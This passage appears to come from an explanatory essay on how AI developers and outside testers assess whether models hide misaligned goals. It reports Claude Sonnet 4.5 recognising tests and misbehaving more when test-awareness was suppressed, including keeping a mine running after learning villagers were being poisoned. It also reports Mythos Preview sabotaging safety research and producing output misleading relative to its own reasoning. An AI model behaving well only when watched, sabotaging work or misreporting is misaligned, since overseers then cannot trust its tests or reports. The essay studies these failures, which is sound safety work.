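These objections reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion only slightly, because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. The reviewers, like the developers, were relying on the model's weakness. They also depended on Anthropic for facts about how it had trained the model. METR tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it wrote the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

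### A test that the model recognises

According to Nanda, Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests was 0 per cent. This result was hard to trust because the model was far better than its predecessors at recognising a test, and often said that it was in one. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that its low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

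Anthropic looked for this awareness in the model's activations and found that some features had grown stronger during training, including one for "fake or suspicious content". Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes how these features responded to a series of emails designed to lure the model into blackmail. Anthropic's researchers also computed directions from prompts about tests and prompts about real use, with the same method they use for persona vectors. They then suppressed the features and directions and ran the tests again.

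Suppressing the right direction made the model talk less about tests and misbehave more. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind put the rate of misaligned behaviour with suppression at roughly 8 per cent. In one scenario, the model managed a mine that sometimes released toxic waste into villages' water. It normally identified the situation as a test and refused to take part. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it continued to maximise production after learning that people were being poisoned.

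The results in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* are more mixed than the single figure of 8 per cent suggests. The effect of suppression on the model's behaviour depended heavily on the set of scenarios and on which direction the researchers suppressed. Even when suppression had the largest effect, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. A version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training was more sensitive to suppression and in some cases did worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that the model improved during training partly because it recognised tests and partly for other reasons.

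The experiment doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 was deliberately deceiving its testers. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. A suppressed direction might also have combined test awareness with something related to ethics, though Anthropic considers this less likely because the prompts used to find the directions did not mention good or bad behaviour. As a control, the researchers disturbed random features with the same strength in a set of simulated conversations. The strongest effects of suppressing test awareness were well outside the range of effects from these random disturbances.

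The 8 per cent also does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the scenarios were contrived and suppressing a direction may put the model into a state that never arises naturally. Anthropic's 2024 sketch proposed a similar experiment, steering a model to believe it was either in a test or in unmonitored use. Its author warned that the steering might itself make the model behave abnormally.

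#### Knowing what to suppress

The researchers could build a direction for test awareness because they already suspected it mattered. Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned tests, which gave them a name for the state and an idea of which prompts would produce it. If it had recognised the tests without saying so, the behavioural results would have been just as good, and nobody would have had the same reason to doubt them.

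Comparing features across training might have revealed the problem anyway, since it doesn't require researchers to choose a feature in advance. But someone would still have had to notice the relevant feature among all those that had changed and understand why it mattered for the tests. The audit therefore supports targeted detection as a way to check a known suspicion. It doesn't rule out a second state that also made the model behave differently in tests and that nobody thought to suppress.

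Anthropic has sometimes left out test results. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card about scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. Haiku 4.5 often said that these were tests, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised them as tests when it didn't say so. Anthropic did not report the full results because it didn't trust them to show how the model would behave in real situations of this kind.

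### Internal evidence in later reports

By 2026, Anthropic was citing internal evidence in its sabotage reports, but it still relied on limits on what its models could do. One report covers Claude Opus 4.6, which employees used heavily for coding, generating data and other tasks. Anthropic states that it does not believe the model has dangerous coherent goals or can deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence.

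METR (2026) lists the general claims behind this conclusion. The first is that any model Anthropic trains by its current methods in the near future is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals. The second is that an assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. This assessment drew on simulated scenarios, interpretability investigations, monitoring and external testing. The third is that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from an assessment of this kind. (Anthropic revised the report during the process, and METR reviewed a version from 11 February and another that it received on 3 March.)

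The second claim is that nobody found anything, and the third is the reason to treat this as evidence that nothing was there. Interpretability can make the third claim more plausible, because a model would have to hide its goals from tools that read its activations as well as from people who read its answers. But the third claim is still about what the model can conceal, so it would be harder to defend for a more capable model, even if the tools found just as little.

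Internal evidence can also reduce a developer's trust in behavioural tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. However, a model that represents this difference has the information it would need to behave well only in tests, so the finding weakens any argument based on good test results alone.

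Outside testers face the same problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. In later tests of Claude models, the institute found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was also significantly more likely to produce output that was misleading when compared with its own written reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. The institute notes that it tests only a limited number of scenarios.

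Testers can find this kind of mismatch only when the reasoning contains something that the output leaves out. Mythos Preview's written reasoning did, so it was useful for detection even though the final output was misleading. Comparing the two would not have revealed a motive missing from both, the possibility METR had raised about Opus 4.
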